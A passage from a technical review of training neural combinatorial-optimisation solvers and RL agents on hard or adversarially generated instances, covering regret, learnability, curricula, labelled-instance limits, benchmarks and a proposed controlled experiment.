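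The augmentation policy also has to keep learning. In another test, Liu, Wang and colleagues froze it after five rounds of adversarial training and used it to generate the same amount of data. The resulting rule took 289 seconds on the larger auctions, compared with 196 seconds for the baseline trained without altered instances. As in routing, instances that were hard for an early version of the solver were of limited use to a later one.

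### Separating failure from unavoidable cost

In wireless communication, an instance with a poor objective value is easily mistaken for a hard one. Liu and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial Training*, study a base station with 16 antennas that transmits to four users at once. A neural network takes as input the channel, which describes how signals travel from each antenna to each user, and outputs a way to combine the signals to maximise the total data rate. A weak channel lowers the rate whatever the network outputs. An attack that only minimises the rate will therefore find weak channels, and training on those may not correct any mistakes. The ASP generator in routing had the same problem when its reward was raw tour length.

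Liu and Yang instead maximise the difference from the optimum,

$$F(x, f(x)) - F(x, f^*(x)),$$

where $F$ is the cost (here the negative data rate), $f(x)$ the network's decision on channel $x$, and $f^*(x)$ the best decision. To follow the gradient of this difference they need to know how the best cost changes with the channel. A result from economics, the envelope theorem, makes this possible without solving each altered problem: for a small change in the input, the best cost changes as if the best decision stayed fixed. They then use the network's own decision in place of the best one, on the grounds that the two are close after ordinary training.

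That last substitution can move the attack in the wrong direction. As an invented example, suppose the cost is $x + (y-x)^2$ for input $x$ and decision $y$, and the network answers $0.9x$. The best decision is $y = x$, so the network's gap is $0.01x^2$, which has a slope of $0.02x$. The substitution gives a slope of $-0.18x$, which has the opposite sign, because it ignores how the best decision changes with the input. The derivation therefore does not guarantee that the altered channels are harder, so the case for the method depends on its results.

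Liu and Yang trained only on Rayleigh channels, in which the signal arrives by many scattered paths. Their method matched ordinary training on these channels. On Rician channels, where one direct path is stronger than the rest, it improved on ordinary training by about 5% of the data rate that a conventional algorithm achieves. The gains were largest when the channels of different users, or of neighbouring antennas, were very similar. In one such test, the method raised a graph network's data rate from 79% to 93% of the conventional algorithm's.

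Two adversarial training methods designed for supervised learning helped only marginally on unfamiliar channels and did worse than ordinary training on channels close to the training data. Liu and Yang attribute the worse performance to altering the channels too much. Their own method starts each batch with an ordinary update, then makes five more while gradually moving the channels away from the originals. Studies of routing and bin packing also found that it helps to keep clean data and limit the attack.

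The method takes six times as much computation as ordinary training once the attacks begin. The ordinary network did not receive the five additional updates per batch, and the study did not test random alterations of the same size. As with the multi-objective solvers, the improvement may therefore come partly from more training or more varied training instances.

### When the optimum is the wrong reference

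In *GENET*, Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2022) argue that even the gap to the optimum can be a poor guide to what a solver should be trained on. They train controllers for three tasks: choosing the quality of a streamed video, setting the rate at which a computer sends data, and assigning requests to servers. In video streaming, the optimum is usually the best result possible with knowledge of future bandwidth. If bandwidth fluctuates unpredictably, every real controller falls far short of this, and more training may not help.

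Their video-streaming example uses two sets of network conditions, X and Y. The controller's gap to the optimum was larger on X, but training on X improved its results there only slightly and made them worse on Y. Training on Y improved its results on both sets. In routing, by contrast, the solver sees the whole map before it starts, so the optimal tour does not depend on hidden information.

Genet compares the learned controller with an existing hand-written rule instead:

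$$\text{Gap}(p) = R_{\text{rule}}(p) - R_{\text{learned}}(p),$$

where $R$ is the average reward under network settings $p$, such as a range of bandwidths and delays. If a simple rule does much better, the learned controller can probably improve. Each round searches for the settings with the largest gap and gives them 30% of the training mixture. The weakness resembles that of HAC's surrogate: if the rule and the controller both do badly, the gap is small and the search overlooks the problem. When Xia and colleagues used a deliberately bad rule, the controller soon beat it everywhere and the search found nothing useful.

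On new conditions from the training range, Genet improved on ordinary reinforcement learning by 8% to 25% for video, 14% to 24% for sending rates and 15% for server assignment. Choosing conditions by the gap to the optimum instead made the controllers learn more slowly. On recorded traffic from real networks, controllers trained with Genet on synthetic conditions alone also did better than ordinarily trained ones. But on one live internet path, where the queue of data was longer than any in training, the sending-rate controller did worse than the rule-based methods.

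Genet also differs from the routing methods in how it treats ordinary training data. It does not deliberately preserve the original mixture, whose share falls to about a tenth by the end of training. When Xia and colleagues guaranteed the original conditions a minimum share, performance got worse, whereas the routing solvers that kept clean maps did better than vanilla training. One likely reason is that Genet selects conditions from within the original range, while a routing attack creates maps that uniform sampling would almost never produce. The original range was also so wide that controllers trained on all of it at once learned poorly, while POMO has no such difficulty with uniform maps.

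## Why can training on the hardest instances fail?

Training on the hardest instances can make a solver worse even when the search finds real failures. The network may be too small, the attack may stay close to its starting maps, or the generator and solver may cycle without improving. Theory and research on other uses of reinforcement learning suggest several other causes, though not all apply to routing solvers.

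### The worst case may be rare

The min-max objective ignores how often each kind of instance occurs. In an invented example, a firm must choose between two policies, here meaning two trained solvers, with these average gaps:

| | Common instances | Rare instances |
|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 1% | 10% |
| Policy Q | 4% | 5% |

Min-max picks Q, because Q's worst gap is 5% and P's is 10%. If a share $r$ of the firm's instances are rare, the average gaps in per cent are

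$$P: \; (1-r) \times 1 + r \times 10 = 1 + 9r, \qquad Q: \; (1-r) \times 4 + r \times 5 = 4 + r .$$

Q is better on average only if $4 + r < 1 + 9r$, so rare instances must make up more than 37.5% of use. If they make up 5%, P averages 1.45% and Q averages 4.05%. Q could still be the right choice if a single very bad solution did disproportionate harm, but a firm that pays for total distance would prefer P.

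Pan and colleagues observed this failure in a learned bin packer. When they trained it only on attacked sequences, it did worse on ordinary ones, so this training would help only if difficult sequences were common.

### Some instances are costly for every solver

An adversary rewarded only for making a solver do badly can choose instances on which any solver would do badly. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case, in which an agent learns to find its way through mazes and an adversary places the walls and the goal. If the adversary is rewarded when the agent fails, it can wall off the goal, and the agent learns nothing from a maze that has no solution.

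Their method, PAIRED, rewards the adversary for regret instead. Since the best achievable result is unknown, PAIRED trains a second agent, the antagonist, and estimates regret as

$$\text{regret} \approx \text{antagonist's best reward} - \text{first agent's average reward},$$

with both agents making several attempts at the same maze. Suppose that reaching the goal earns more when it takes fewer steps. In a sealed maze both agents earn 0, so the regret is 0. If the antagonist earns 0.8 in a simple maze and 0.6 in a longer one, and the first agent fails in both, the simple maze has the higher regret. The adversary therefore prefers the easiest maze that the first agent can't yet solve, and has to find harder ones as that agent improves.

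Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on human-designed mazes. Each figure covers 50 trials, ten for each of five training runs.

| Test maze | Trained on random mazes | Cost-maximising adversary | PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0% solved | 10% | 40% |
| Maze | 0% solved | 0% | 18% |

They also trained a simulated hopping robot while an adversary pushed on its joints. Once the adversary trained to minimise the robot's reward could use its full strength, the reward fell to zero and stayed there. The PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible.

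PAIRED depends on its antagonist just as HAC depends on its surrogate. *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the curriculum stalls if the antagonist stops improving. It also notes that, in tasks with many parts, maximising regret can lead the generator to add as many parts as possible, which may slow learning more than choosing environments at random would.

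Every TSP instance has a valid tour, so an adversary that generates instances cannot make an unsolvable one. It can still waste training by spreading the cities out. ASP's generator probably did this, but no experiment isolated the effect of the generator's tour-length reward.

### Regret that training cannot reduce

Choosing instances by regret, even when regret is calculated exactly, can keep a solver training on instances from which it can learn nothing more. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) illustrates this with a T-shaped maze in which the agent must turn left or right without seeing which arm holds the goal. It earns 1 for the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one. Guessing earns 0 on average, while an agent that knew where the goal was would earn 1, so the regret stays at 1 however long training lasts.

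Suppose the generator can also produce ordinary mazes worth at most 0.9. An agent that can solve none of them has a regret of at most 0.9 on them, so a generator that maximises regret keeps choosing T-mazes. The worst-case regret is already as low as it can be, but the agent never learns to solve ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

This failure occurred in several experiments that used exact regret. In one, the agent had to pull the correct lever out of 64, and the generator controlled whether the answer was shown. Hiding the answer also multiplied the rewards by ten. The generator hid it almost every time, and the agent then failed even when the answer was shown. Similarly, the generator for a simulated four-legged robot tended to produce levels that required an unknown action, and the robot scored −50 when later tested on walking.

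Their alternative, ReMiDi, trains on the highest-regret levels first, then excludes them and any others that look the same to the agent. It keeps the agent's behaviour on those levels roughly fixed while the agent learns the rest. With ReMiDi, the agent solved every lever problem whose answer was visible, and the four-legged robot scored 257. But Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to contain regret that no agent could remove, and acknowledge that stagnation was not a major problem in many earlier benchmarks.

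Xia and colleagues observed a related failure in a learned controller for video streaming, which had no access to future bandwidth. An ordinary routing solver receives the whole map, but it could fail in the same way if its input omitted relevant information. For example, a solver given only coordinates has no information about which streets are one-way, so a generator that controlled the road network could keep producing maps on which the solver did badly. This is an inference, since the road-network experiments did not include such a generator.

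### Poor estimates of regret

Most tasks are too complicated to compute regret exactly, so researchers estimate it. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked two common estimates on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot navigation task. One compares the agent's highest reward on a level with the reward it predicted. The other averages how far results exceeded the agent's predictions. Neither reliably identified the levels the agent solved sometimes but not always. The first was slightly higher on levels the agent solved more often, and the second also gave high scores to many levels the agent had already mastered. Training on the highest-scoring levels therefore wasted a lot of experience.

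Rutherford and colleagues suggest that the agent's predictions were poor because it could see only part of its surroundings. Their alternative, Sampling For Learnability, needs no predictions. If the agent solves a level with probability $p$, its learnability is

$$p(1-p).$$

The first factor is the chance that the agent gets a success to learn from, and the second is its room for improvement. By default, the method tries the current agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. It then draws half of each training batch from these and half from new random levels.

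The agents were tested on a sample of 10,000 solvable levels and compared on the levels where each did worst. In single-robot navigation, all the methods had similar average success over the full sample, but learnability sampling did better on the worst levels. It also beat the regret-based methods on the worst levels in two grid-world tasks. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) has since adopted the learnability score.

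In single-robot navigation, a score close to true regret performed about as well as learnability when restricted to solvable levels. Without this restriction, the same score performed badly because it favoured levels with no solution, so regret itself was not the problem.

In routing, HAC can also mistake hard maps for easy ones when both the solver and the surrogate do poorly on them. The HAC experiments do not show how often this misdirects training.

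### No successes, no learning signal

Learnability also explains why a pass-or-fail reward teaches nothing on an instance that the solver always fails. Let the reward $r$ be 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its average is $p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$. The policy-gradient formula used by REINFORCE gives

$$\nabla_\theta p = \mathbb{E}\big((r-p)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of the answer that the solver produced. This is a covariance, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its size:

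$$\lVert \nabla_\theta p \rVert^2 \le p(1-p)\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2 .$$

Unless the last factor grows without limit, the gradient vanishes as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. The problem is worse in practice because training uses a small sample. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models to reason, samples several answers to each problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, or all are right, every difference is zero. With eight answers, the chance of a mixed group is $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$:

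| Success rate $p$ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance $p(1-p)$ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Chance of a mixed group | 0% | 8% | 57% | 99% | 57% | 0% |

Training sets often include problems that the model fails on every attempt. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a language model failed all eight attempts on 823 of 5,584 mathematics training problems (15%). *POPE* (2026) describes how these failures reinforce themselves, because training improves the model on easy problems while learning on the hard ones stops.

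Several studies therefore recommend problems of intermediate difficulty. *SPEED-RL* (2025) proved that a problem's success rate is related to the signal-to-noise ratio of its gradient, and concluded that a curriculum should favour problems with intermediate success rates. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) applied learnability sampling to language models. Across several models and datasets, this method reached higher final accuracy than ordinary training and could do so in a third of the steps.

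Training on hard problems can also make a model worse. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained two mathematics models on easy, medium and hard problems separately. Medium problems helped most and hard ones least, and combining easy and medium problems worked better than using the full dataset. When a model trained on one problem at a time, some hard problems left it worse than before. This is probably because GRPO strongly rewards lucky successes. If only one answer in a group of eight is correct, dividing by the standard deviation gives it a weight of 2.65, compared with 1 for each correct answer when half are correct. In one geometry problem, the rewarded answer was correct but had no reasoning behind it.

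*Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) found that small models trained without the two hardest of a mathematics dataset's five difficulty levels did about as well as models trained on all five, and needed only about 45% as many training steps. Models trained on a random subset of the same size did worse than those trained on the full dataset, so the benefit came from leaving out hard problems rather than from using fewer problems.

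Other results favour hard examples. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, ranked school mathematics problems by how often a model solved them, then trained the model on a tenth of the problems. The table gives the improvement in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
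| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |

Training on the hardest problems worked best for all three models, although training on a random selection came within five points. Pikus and colleagues explain the result with the same theory. For Qwen3-4B, 34% of training steps on the hardest problems had mixed outcomes, compared with 4% on the easiest, which the model soon solved every time. Even the hardest tenth of a school-level dataset evidently contains many problems that a capable model sometimes solves. On a much harder competition test with 15 questions, only the model trained on the hardest problems improved, from 33.3% to 40.0%, or one more correct answer.

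The apparent disagreement is therefore partly about the meaning of "hard". *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that favours difficult problems but excludes impossible ones. If a model solves a problem in $s$ of $n$ attempts, the score is $1 - s/n$, or zero if $s = 0$. With eight attempts, one success scores 0.875 and four score 0.5. The expected score for eight attempts is highest at a success rate of about 26%, whereas learnability is highest at 50%. The score guides a program that keeps generating new problems. On DICE, one of five reasoning tasks, the paper's model scored 71.8 after long training, while the baselines levelled off at 33.3.

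The best difficulty to target may also change during training. *CVPO* (2026) starts with problems that the model solves about half the time and moves to harder ones when progress stalls. But a model can sometimes solve a problem without learning to solve it reliably. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) identified problems that a model still solved less than 10% of the time at the end of training, even though it had produced correct answers to them earlier.

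Changing the problem or the reward can restore some of the training signal. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrote problems in easier formats, such as multiple choice, and found that the gains carried over to the original versions. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* scored the steps of an answer without using the answer key. On difficult problems, this improved the model, but less than using the answer key did.

Routing solvers have a graded reward. If a solver samples tours of length 8.2, 8.5 and 8.9 on a map whose best tour is 7.0, all three are poor, but REINFORCE can still make the shortest more likely. The signal disappears only if all the tours have the same length. The findings from language models therefore do not transfer directly to the TSP. They would be more relevant to a solver rewarded only for valid solutions, such as one that must satisfy every clause of a SAT formula, but this is an inference.

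### The order of training

A solver can also fail because it meets difficult instances too early, or stops practising easier ones. Lisicki, Afkanpour and Taylor (2020), in *Evaluating Curriculum Learning Strategies in Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, tested this with an Attention Model on the TSP, using the number of cities as the measure of difficulty. They compared six training schedules:

- three that used only 20, 50 or 100 cities
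- one that chose a random size between 4 and 100 for each epoch
- one that steadily increased the size from 4 to 100
- an adaptive staircase, which moved up a size when the gap fell below 5% and down when it did not, while also practising on randomly chosen smaller sizes

Solvers whose training did not return to earlier sizes improved at first, then became worse on sizes far from the one currently used for training. Steadily increasing the size did not prevent this forgetting. Training on random sizes gave the most even performance, though with larger gaps than most other schedules. The staircase schedule had the best balance between average performance and forgetting.

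These experiments showed forgetting in a learned solver, although the instances differed in size rather than in how badly the solver did on them. Forgetting could also explain Zhou and colleagues' results, in which POMO got worse on clean maps after training for a long time only on altered ones.

Starting directly with the largest instances can even worsen results on those instances. In *Curriculum Learning with GNN-based Reinforcement Learning for Job Shop Scheduling*, Vasudevan, Hoss and Klarmann (2026) trained one scheduler only on problems with 30 jobs and 30 machines. They trained another for the same total number of steps, split equally between 10 × 10, 20 × 20 and 30 × 30 problems, in that order. At the largest size, the second scheduler's gap to a simple scheduling rule was 8.6 percentage points lower, and its training took about 50 fewer hours. Direct training gave worse results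 only at this largest target size. When the target was 20 × 20 or 25 × 25, training on smaller problems first still saved time but left the gap at the target size just over one percentage point higher than direct training did.

Training from easy to hard is not always best. *Curriculum Learning In Job Shop Scheduling Using Reinforcement Learning* (Waubert de Puiseau, Tercan and Meisen, 2023) found that starting with the hardest instances worked best on problems with six jobs and six machines. The benefit was small. The summary reports 3.2% shorter schedules, but the detailed results show a reduction of only 0.5 percentage points in the optimality gap. The paper measured hardness by the finishing time that a simple rule achieved, which is high for any instance with a lot of work, even an easy one. In language models, *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found no consistent benefit from an easy-to-hard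 order over random sampling.

### What an efficient generator cannot label

Supervised training has a further limit because every instance needs a correct answer. In *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) proved that a polynomial-time generator of labelled instances for an NP-hard yes-or-no problem can cover only an easier part of that problem.

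The proof concerns how easily someone can check an answer. For the question "Is there a tour shorter than 100 km?", such a tour is a short proof of "yes". Problems with short proofs of "yes" form the class NP, and those with short proofs of "no" form coNP. The theorem assumes that the two classes differ, as most researchers believe.

Suppose a generator flips coins and produces an instance with its correct label. Anyone with a record of the flips can rerun the generator and check that it gives the same instance and label, so the record is a short proof of the label, whether "yes" or "no". Every instance the generator can produce has such a proof, so the problem restricted to those instances lies in both NP and coNP. An NP-hard problem cannot lie in both unless the two classes are equal, so the generator must miss some instances, and the ones it produces form an easier problem.

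This also limits any search for hard labelled instances, since even the hardest one that an efficient generator can produce belongs to the easier problem. The limit still applies when the generator starts from a few instances labelled by a slow exact solver and alters them, as Geisler and colleagues did with label-preserving changes to SAT formulas.

Yehuda and colleagues observed the danger in practice with a network that predicted whether the results of one database query always include those of another. They labelled a small set of query pairs with a theorem prover, then generated 99 more from each pair by making changes that preserved the label. The network was 94.2% accurate on new pairs made in the same way. Its accuracy fell on a test set of all 537 million pairs of a certain small size, even though always answering "no" would have scored above 90%. It fell further on a balanced set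 of larger queries.

The theorem does not apply to reinforcement learning without labels, as Yehuda and colleagues state. Sampling points uniformly can produce any TSP map in the square, and training needs only the length of the solver's own tour. POMO and HAC therefore avoid this limit, though their training maps can still be too narrow for the reasons seen in experiments.

An easier problem can also be enough for a particular use. *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (2026) builds correctly labelled formulas without running a solver and matches their structure to the target benchmark. This made data generation orders of magnitude faster and improved the networks trained on those formulas.

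## How should claims of better generalisation be tested?

A solver trained on hard instances can beat an ordinary one for reasons unrelated to hardness. It may have trained for longer, made more attempts at each test instance, or been tested on maps that resemble its training data. Most experiments so far fail to rule out at least one of these explanations. The largest recent benchmark of learned routing solvers doesn't settle the question either, because it includes no solver trained on hard instances.

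### What a convincing test needs

The test maps should come from sources that played no part in designing the method, and they should be hard enough to separate good solvers from better ones. *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) trains solvers only on maps of 100 uniformly distributed cities and tests them on 15 other combinations of layout and size. At 1,000 cities, its larger networks had gaps below 1.3% on uniform, explosion and implosion maps. Clustered maps were the hardest, so tests should include them. Network size also affects the results, so it should be the same for every method.

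Changes in layout and size should be tested separately. *MixRoute* keeps every test instance at 100 locations and covers 12 kinds of shift in at least 54 datasets, so a change in size can't explain a failure. However, its comparison with other learned solvers doesn't control for training budget, because MixRoute was trained on 65 million instances and the others were models that other researchers had already trained with their own budgets and released.

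Training budgets should include the computation used to make the hard instances. If making a hard map takes twice as much computation as training on one, and half of each batch is hard, the average map takes 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 units, where 1 unit is the computation needed to train on one map. After the same number of epochs, the solver trained on hard maps has therefore used twice as much computation as one trained only on clean maps. Test budgets matter just as much, since the best of three models' tours will usually beat a single model's.

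A single training run per method is not enough when the differences are small. On 100-city rotation maps, CNF's gap was 0.193% and HAC's was 0.204%. If gaps varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02 points, five runs of each method would give a standard error of

$$0.02 \times \sqrt{2/5} \approx 0.013$$

for the difference between their averages. That is larger than the difference itself, which is 0.011.

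Tests should report the worst results as well as the average, because two solvers can have the same average gap while one fails much more badly on rare maps. This happened with HAC and COGS on TSPLib50. A defended solver should also be tested against an attack it was not trained on, because the original attack may no longer find hard maps, as happened with POMO after vanilla adversarial training.

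### The 2026 benchmark

Ba and colleagues tested 17 learned solvers on 228 TSP and 110 CVRP instances with up to 100,000 locations. The TSP instances include TSPLIB, maps of towns in various countries, circuit layouts and artificial clusters. Each solver had to use one model for every instance, without extra decoding strategies such as data augmentation. A solver failed on an instance if it ran out of memory, took more than ten hours or had a gap above 100%.

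They compared the solvers with two simple rules, nearest neighbour and random insertion. Random insertion picks a city at random and inserts it where it lengthens the tour least. The table gives average gaps for these rules and four of the learned construction solvers.

| TSP method | 1,000 uniform cities | Benchmark, under 1,000 | Benchmark, 1,000 to 10,000 | Benchmark, 10,000 to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
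| Nearest neighbour | 25.02% | 25.29% | 26.66% | 25.01% |
| Random insertion | 13.10% | 10.60% | 15.32% | 16.37% |
| BQ | 2.29% | 5.00% | 19.03% | 52.00% |
| LEHD | 3.12% | 4.85% | 20.13% | 49.35% |
| L2C-Insert | 4.76% | 4.39% | 18.12% | 30.94% |
| L2R | 4.49% | 5.89% | 9.22% | 8.52% |

On uniform maps, all four learned solvers easily beat both rules, random insertion and nearest neighbour. On benchmark maps with 1,000 to 10,000 cities, three of them lost to random insertion, which took an average of 0.05 seconds. On the largest maps, the same three also lost to nearest neighbour. L2R, which narrows down the candidate cities at each step, beat both rules throughout.

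On the CVRP, random insertion did very badly, but nearest neighbour had a smaller gap (15.18%) than BQ, LEHD and three other learned solvers (17.96% to 20.28%) on instances with 1,000 to 10,000 customers. There were only five such instances, so the TSP evidence is stronger.

Size alone doesn't explain these failures. L2C-Insert had a gap of 7.76% on maps of 10,000 uniformly distributed cities but 18.12% on benchmark maps that were all smaller, so the layout of the cities must account for much of the difference.

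The procedure makes some solvers look better than they are in two ways. First, each solver's average covers only the instances it completed. BQ's overall gap of 14.02% is slightly better than random insertion's 14.12%, but BQ failed on 64 of the 228 maps, including 46 of the 50 largest. Second, when a solver had several released versions, Ba and colleagues reported the one that did best on the benchmark, which helps solvers with many versions.

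Every model in the benchmark was trained on uniformly distributed points. The results therefore show that narrow training is a serious problem, but not whether training on hard instances would fix it.

### CNF on benchmark instances

Zhu and colleagues ran the released three-copy version of CNF and an ordinary POMO on benchmark instances. Two of the researchers, Yaoxin Wu and Zhiguang Cao, had also helped develop CNF, so the test was not independent.

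| Test instances | POMO | CNF, three copies |
|---|---|---|
| TSPLIB, under 200 cities | 4.63% | 1.01% |
| TSPLIB, 200 to 500 | 10.46% | 9.43% |
| TSPLIB, 500 to 1,000 | 26.31% | 28.53% |
| TSPLIB, 1,000 to 5,000 | 64.84% | 59.08% |
| CVRPLIB, under 200 customers | 6.75% | 6.41% |
| CVRPLIB, 200 to 500 | 14.95% | 14.90% |
| CVRPLIB, 500 to 1,002 | 41.15% | 41.13% |

CNF did much better than POMO on small TSP maps, which were close to its training size, but slightly worse on maps of 500 to 1,000 cities. It made almost no difference on the CVRP. CNF also took three times as long on the TSP maps, and the test did not compare it with a group of three ordinary POMO models.

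The large improvement on small maps may come from only a few of those maps. Zhu and colleagues averaged the tour lengths before computing the gap, so maps with long tours count for more. Suppose a solver returns 1,100 on a map whose best tour is 1,000, and 101,000 on a map whose best tour is 100,000. Its gaps are 10% and 1%, which average 5.5%, but the gap between the average lengths is only 1.1%. Publishing the result for every map would let readers check whether a few maps account for the improvement.

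### Hard to solve well or slow to solve

An instance can be called hard because a solver returns a poor solution or takes a long time. *Towards a General Framework for Predicting and Explaining the Hardness* (2025) describes earlier TSP studies that measured hardness by comparing the tour from 2-opt, a simple local search, with the optimum, and others that used Concorde's running time.

The two measures suit different solvers. A construction solver such as POMO takes one step per city whatever the layout, so its running time can't be used to tell which maps are hard for it. An exact solver that finishes always has a gap of zero, so only its running time varies. Which maps are hard also depends on the solver, even among conventional heuristics. According to *Revisit the Algorithm Selection Problem for TSP* (2023), the regularity of a map can indicate its difficulty for ant colony optimisation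 but not for Lin–Kernighan local search.

In *Hard Instances on Demand*, Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026) search for instances that make exact solvers slow. For the TSP, they represent 20 cities by the 190 distances between them. A general-purpose optimiser proposes the distances, the exact solver Concorde solves the instance, and the optimiser uses the running time to choose its next proposal. The optimiser needs no gradients or knowledge of how Concorde works. They recommend trying 20 optimisers with 15,000 proposals per run, then giving the best ones 100,000.

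Concorde makes some random choices, so they measured each final instance again with random seeds that the search had not used.

| TSP instance | Time, seeds used in the search | Time, new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, 20 cities | 0.70 s | 0.79 s |
| Hardest TSPLIB map measured, 229 cities | 2.34 s | 2.24 s |
| One optimiser's best, 20 cities | 9.97 s | 1.31 s |
| Another optimiser's best, 20 cities | 13.5 s | 7.99 s |

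Most of the third instance's apparent hardness disappeared with new seeds, so the search had partly exploited the random choices produced by the original seeds. The last instance still took ten times as long to solve as the random one.

Instances designed to be hard for one solver were often not hard for another. One scheduling instance took 18.2 seconds with the solver it was designed to slow down and 0.33 seconds with another. A larger instance was hard for both solvers tested. Its target solver took 239 seconds, and the other could not prove an optimum within 600 seconds.

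Goerigk and Maher (2018), in *Generating Hard Instances for Robust Combinatorial Optimization*, avoid targeting any particular solver. In their problems the costs are uncertain, and the goal is to find the solution $x$ with the lowest cost in its worst scenario. They change the cost vectors $c^1, \dots, c^N$ to make even the best solution as expensive as possible:

$$\max_{c^1,\dots,c^N} \; \min_x \; \max_j \; c^j x .$$

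Each cost can change only by a limited amount, and the total in each scenario stays the same. This tends to bring the best solutions closer together, which makes it harder to prove that one of them is optimal. In an example with four items, the optimal cost rose from 8 to 10 and the commercial solver CPLEX needed 16 times as much work. On robust TSPs with 16 cities, the average solving time rose from 67 seconds to more than 1,000, and one instance took over 500 times longer to solve.

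### Would these instances test a learned solver?

Instances that slow down an exact solver have the advantage that nobody chose them to suit a particular learned solver or its training method. But near-optimal solutions to many of them may be easy to find. Fravel and colleagues ran 2-opt 300 times on the last instance in the table, and 262 runs came within 1% of the best tour. Concorde probably spends its time ruling out many tours of nearly equal length, and a learned solver that picks one of those tours makes only a tiny error. Near-optimal solutions may also be easy to find for Goerigk and Maher's instances, since their method narrows the differences between good solutions. On another slow TSP instance, however, only 86 of the 300 2-opt runs came within 1%.

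The formats don't match either. Fravel and colleagues' distances need not correspond to points on a map, so POMO can't take them as input, and Goerigk and Maher's problems have several sets of costs. It is also unclear whether extreme instances resemble real ones. *A Novel Feature-Based Approach to Characterize Algorithm Performance* (2012), which evolved maps to be hard for 2-opt, does not settle this.

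The search method is more useful than the instances. Fravel and colleagues note that it can maximise any number researchers can measure reliably, so it could search for instances with a large optimality gap instead of a long running time. A 100-city map has 200 coordinates, about as many numbers as their TSP search already handles. Concorde took about 0.1 seconds on a typical TSPLIB map of up to 300 cities, so 100,000 exact solutions would take roughly three hours. Because the search doesn't use the solver's gradients, it could expose failures that HAC-style training missed.

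### A decisive experiment

A suitable solver is a single standard POMO for the 100-city TSP. It is cheap to train, most of the relevant studies use it or something similar, and Concorde can supply exact optima. Researchers would first train five copies on uniform maps from different random starts. Each copy would then continue in four separate ways:

| Training arm | Maps |
|---|---|
| Clean | Uniform |
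| Varied | A fixed mixture of uniform, clustered and partly empty layouts |
| Hard | Half uniform, half uniform maps altered by HAC's generator |
| Varied and hard | Half from the varied mixture, half from that mixture after HAC's alterations |

The generator would make new hard maps in every epoch, and all maps would have equal weight. Half of the maps in both hard arms would stay unaltered to guard against forgetting. Each of the 20 runs would get 48 hours on the same type of processor, including the time spent making hard maps, for a total of 960 hours, not counting the initial training. Saving the models during training would also allow a comparison after equal numbers of updates.

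The main test would use 10,000 maps, each with 100 points drawn from one of the country or circuit maps in Ba and colleagues' benchmark. These maps would have real layouts and be the same size as the training maps. TSPLIB is a poorer choice because several studies of hard-instance training have already used it. The researchers would report the average gap over all maps and over the worst 0.5%, and give every arm the same number of attempts. Separate tests would cover new uniform maps, the full-sized benchmark and a fresh black-box search against each final solver.

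Researchers should also decide in advance how small a difference counts as a tie, say 0.1 percentage points. If the difference between two arms had a standard deviation of 0.05 points across the five starting copies, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±0.06 points. Two arms would tie only if the whole interval lay within 0.1 points of zero. If the interval crossed that limit, researchers would need more runs.

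| Hard compared with clean | Varied and hard compared with varied | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Hardness helps even when the maps are already varied |
| Better | Tie | Hardness mainly substitutes for variety |
| Tie | Better | Hardness helps only with varied starting maps |
| Tie | Tie | Hardness adds nothing at equal compute |

Comparing the varied arm with the clean one would show whether variety helps by itself. If all four arms tied, extra training or extra attempts would become the most likely explanation for many earlier gains. If the hard arms tied with the others on average but did better on the worst 0.5%, that would support the narrower claim that hard instances prevent rare failures. If the hard arms did better only against HAC's own attack, they would have learned to resist that attack without generalising better.

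If the hard arm beat the clean one, a fifth arm would be worth adding, with cities moved the same distances but in random directions. The original HAC experiments lacked this control. If the random arm did as well as the hard one, the solver's errors would have contributed nothing to the improvement.
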